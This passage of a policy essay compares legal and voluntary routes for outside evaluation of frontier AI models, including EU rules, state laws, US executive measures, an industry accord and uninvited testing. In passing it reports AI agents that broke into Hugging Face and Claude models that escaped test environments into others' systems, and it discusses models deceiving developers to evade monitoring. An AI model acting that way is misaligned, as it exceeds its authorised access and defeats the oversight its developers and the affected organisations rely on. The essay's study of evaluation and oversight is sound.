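The European Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and other information. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts who are independent of AI companies.

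The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission would not have to prove that a developer left something out deliberately.

These powers let the Commission choose the evaluator, but the developer may still run the model. If the Commission's experts work through the developer's API, they will have the same trouble as METR in confirming which model they are testing. Confidentiality rules also limit what they can publish. The Act's preamble says that its duties should generally not apply to a model used only for internal work that customers don't depend on. This might exclude the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission has had the powers for only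 four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but can show its compliance another way.

Before releasing a model that could pose serious risks, a signatory to the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate it, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory chooses the evaluators. According to Apollo Research, the Code treats access to written reasoning, activations, gradients and output probabilities, where appropriate, as adequate for in-house evaluators. Apollo wants governments to clarify what access outside evaluators should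 get.

The Code is more specific about testing after release. Signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when publishing their findings, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than most evaluators have negotiated, though the company still sets the criteria for admitting them.

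Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These reports would give the AI Office a reason to open an evaluation, but they depend on the developer noticing the incident and recognising that it is serious.

### How the EU audits social media

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has a longer track record, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It therefore applies to AI models mainly where one of these services uses them. Each service must pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses the auditor, but it must provide all relevant data, open its premises, answer questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the work. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same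 firm can't do the audits for more than ten years in a row.

If auditors couldn't examine something, the DSA also requires their report to explain why. The company must publish the report and may remove confidential material, but it has to send regulators the full version with its reasons for the cuts, so they can judge the redactions themselves. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction by Anthropic, but no regulator has to review the redacted material.

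Researchers have a separate route to a platform's internal data, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. The company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it must then propose another way to meet the request. Researchers must commit to making their results freely available. AI evaluators have no similar arrangement, in which a regulator decides who gets access and publication is required rather than something the developer grants.

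In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data. X's terms of service had forbidden researchers to collect the data independently. X challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A right of access is clearly not enough if the company can comply badly, and regulators took years to reach even these decisions.

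### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. When they release a new one, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU's rules may not cover internal use.

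Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't depend on who hears the statement, so it could cover a developer's answer to an evaluator's question. It would be harder to apply to a developer that supplies a weaker model without saying so. A developer can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises outside testing before every major release, the state can enforce that promise, at least until the developer rewrites it.

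The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of $600 million.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

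- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

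The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal and colleagues. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt. It is less clear whether the incident fits the fourth category. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and it isn't obvious that a hacking test is "designed to elicit" attempts to deceive the developer. If such a test is not, the answer would depend on whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer judges first.

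Other incidents have probably fallen below the threshold too. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. A law that applies only after an injury will not cover most of the near misses that evaluators could learn from. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

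New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, gives outside evaluators no right to enter a company or test its models. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

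### Volunteering for Washington

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. PPC Land describes the order's main feature as a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order, which required developers to share certain test results. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

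It is debatable how voluntary this access is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the government can get access to models up to 30 days before release and that Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Other developers may well volunteer access to avoid similar treatment.

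The government would choose the evaluator, which is better than letting the developer choose. But the public can't tell what the evaluator may ask for or publish. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials were withholding the details. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can already be a crime, so the order needs no special penalty for lying. A private evaluator such as METR has no equivalent protection.

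The government can also set terms as a customer. Apollo Research suggests using provisions of the 2026 defence authorisation act to require standard evaluations of AI systems that the government buys for high-stakes uses. A developer could refuse, but it would lose the contract.

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, though Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed legislation would. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go furthest on access. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without complying. With the weights, the government could run its own copy of a model instead of depending on the developer's API,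 but it would also have to protect those very valuable files from theft.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to be more willing to legislate when they take control of both chambers in January, but the White House may resist.

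### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on September 29, is a pledge that creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models: internal controls and monitoring, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

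Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. This resembles a financial auditor's test of internal controls and has the same weakness as a SOC 2 report, because an auditor could truthfully find that a weak control works as designed.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is a little odd, because an auditor may start work before the company has decided what standards to meet. The auditor could use that month to criticise weak standards, but it could also end up helping to write the standards it later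 audits.

Critics of the accord mostly object that the companies can set its terms. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Auditors have complained too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules, partly because careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. Both arguments come from people who sell audits and might gain from stricter rules on who can do the work, but the experiment with pollution auditors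 in Gujarat supports them.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants governments to require developers to give evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic has voluntarily agreed to do with METR. This access is the first step in a three-part plan to slow AI development. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which seems right, because evaluators can't see the next model in training through an API.

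In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. A legal requirement would stop a company from ending the evaluators' access, but who appoints them would matter just as much. If a law let each company pick its own evaluators, a company could replace a difficult team with a friendlier one.

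Some of the opposition concerns Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. That possibility is a reason to scrutinize the limits on speed, but a weaker objection to embedded evaluators, who would be as intrusive at Anthropic as anywhere else. Axios (December 2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

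Others think Anthropic is asking for too little. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's essay came out six weeks later, so it may reflect a change of position. The wording of a bill would be better evidence than a list of principles of what Anthropic is prepared to accept.

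| Instrument and status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who supplies the tools | May the evaluator publish? | Penalty for misleading the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Commission | Developer provides access; experts can bring their own tests | Only within confidentiality rules | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Developer | Mostly developer | Yes, after release, normally within 30 business days | None of its own; the AI Act's fines may apply |
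| EU Digital Services Act audits, in force | Platform | Platform provides data and premises | Platform must publish, with cuts that regulators can see | Up to 6% of turnover |
| California's SB 53, in force | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | By agreement | Up to $1 million for some false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | By agreement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations it covers |
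| June 2026 executive order, voluntary | Government | Not public | Not public | General law on lying to federal agencies |
| White House accord, a pledge | Company | Company | Reports go to the board | None |
| Amodei's plan, a proposal | Unsettled | Company, through employee-like access | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Testing without an invitation

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by opening an ordinary account and testing the public product. The developer then doesn't choose the evaluator and can't redact the report. It also can't prepare a special model if it doesn't recognise the account.

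Uninvited testers risk losing their accounts or being threatened with a lawsuit, because looking for dangerous behaviour often means sending prompts that a company's terms forbid. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that its image generator could reproduce frames from films, then banned him again when he opened another account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments to protect such work.

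A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. A company can't easily tell a researcher who asks for bomb-making instructions from someone who wants to make a bomb. So Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or that companies at least explain suspensions and let researchers appeal. Companies' own special access programmes are not a good substitute, because companies can favour researchers they like.

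Vetting protects a researcher's account, but it can also help the company identify which account to watch. If the outside body gives the company a list of names, an unscrupulous developer could send those people a more cautious model, much as Uber singled out inspectors in Portland. The body could instead keep the list to itself and step in only when the company suspends someone on it. The company would then not know in advance who was testing, but some tests would be interrupted.

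A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but someone who studies a model's bias or its medical advice may not count as a security researcher. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of AI research, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans rather than copyright law. Legislators could fix this by directly protecting good-faith testing of AI. The EU's Code of Practice offers some of this protection by banning retaliation, but a company can reasonably read the ban as covering only the evaluators it has admitted.

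Ordinary accounts don't give access to internal models, raw reasoning or versions without safeguards. Some developers also now ask customers to prove who they are before using certain models, which makes anonymous testing harder. These accounts are mostly useful as a second source to compare with invited evaluators' findings.

Regulators could do this kind of testing with less risk than a graduate student would face. EU product safety rules already let authorities acquire samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act gives the AI Office the same powers over systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. In principle, the office could demand access under Article 92, buy a subscription under another name, and compare the results from each. The developer would know about only one of the tests, and could face a fine if it had lied about which model it was giving the Commission.
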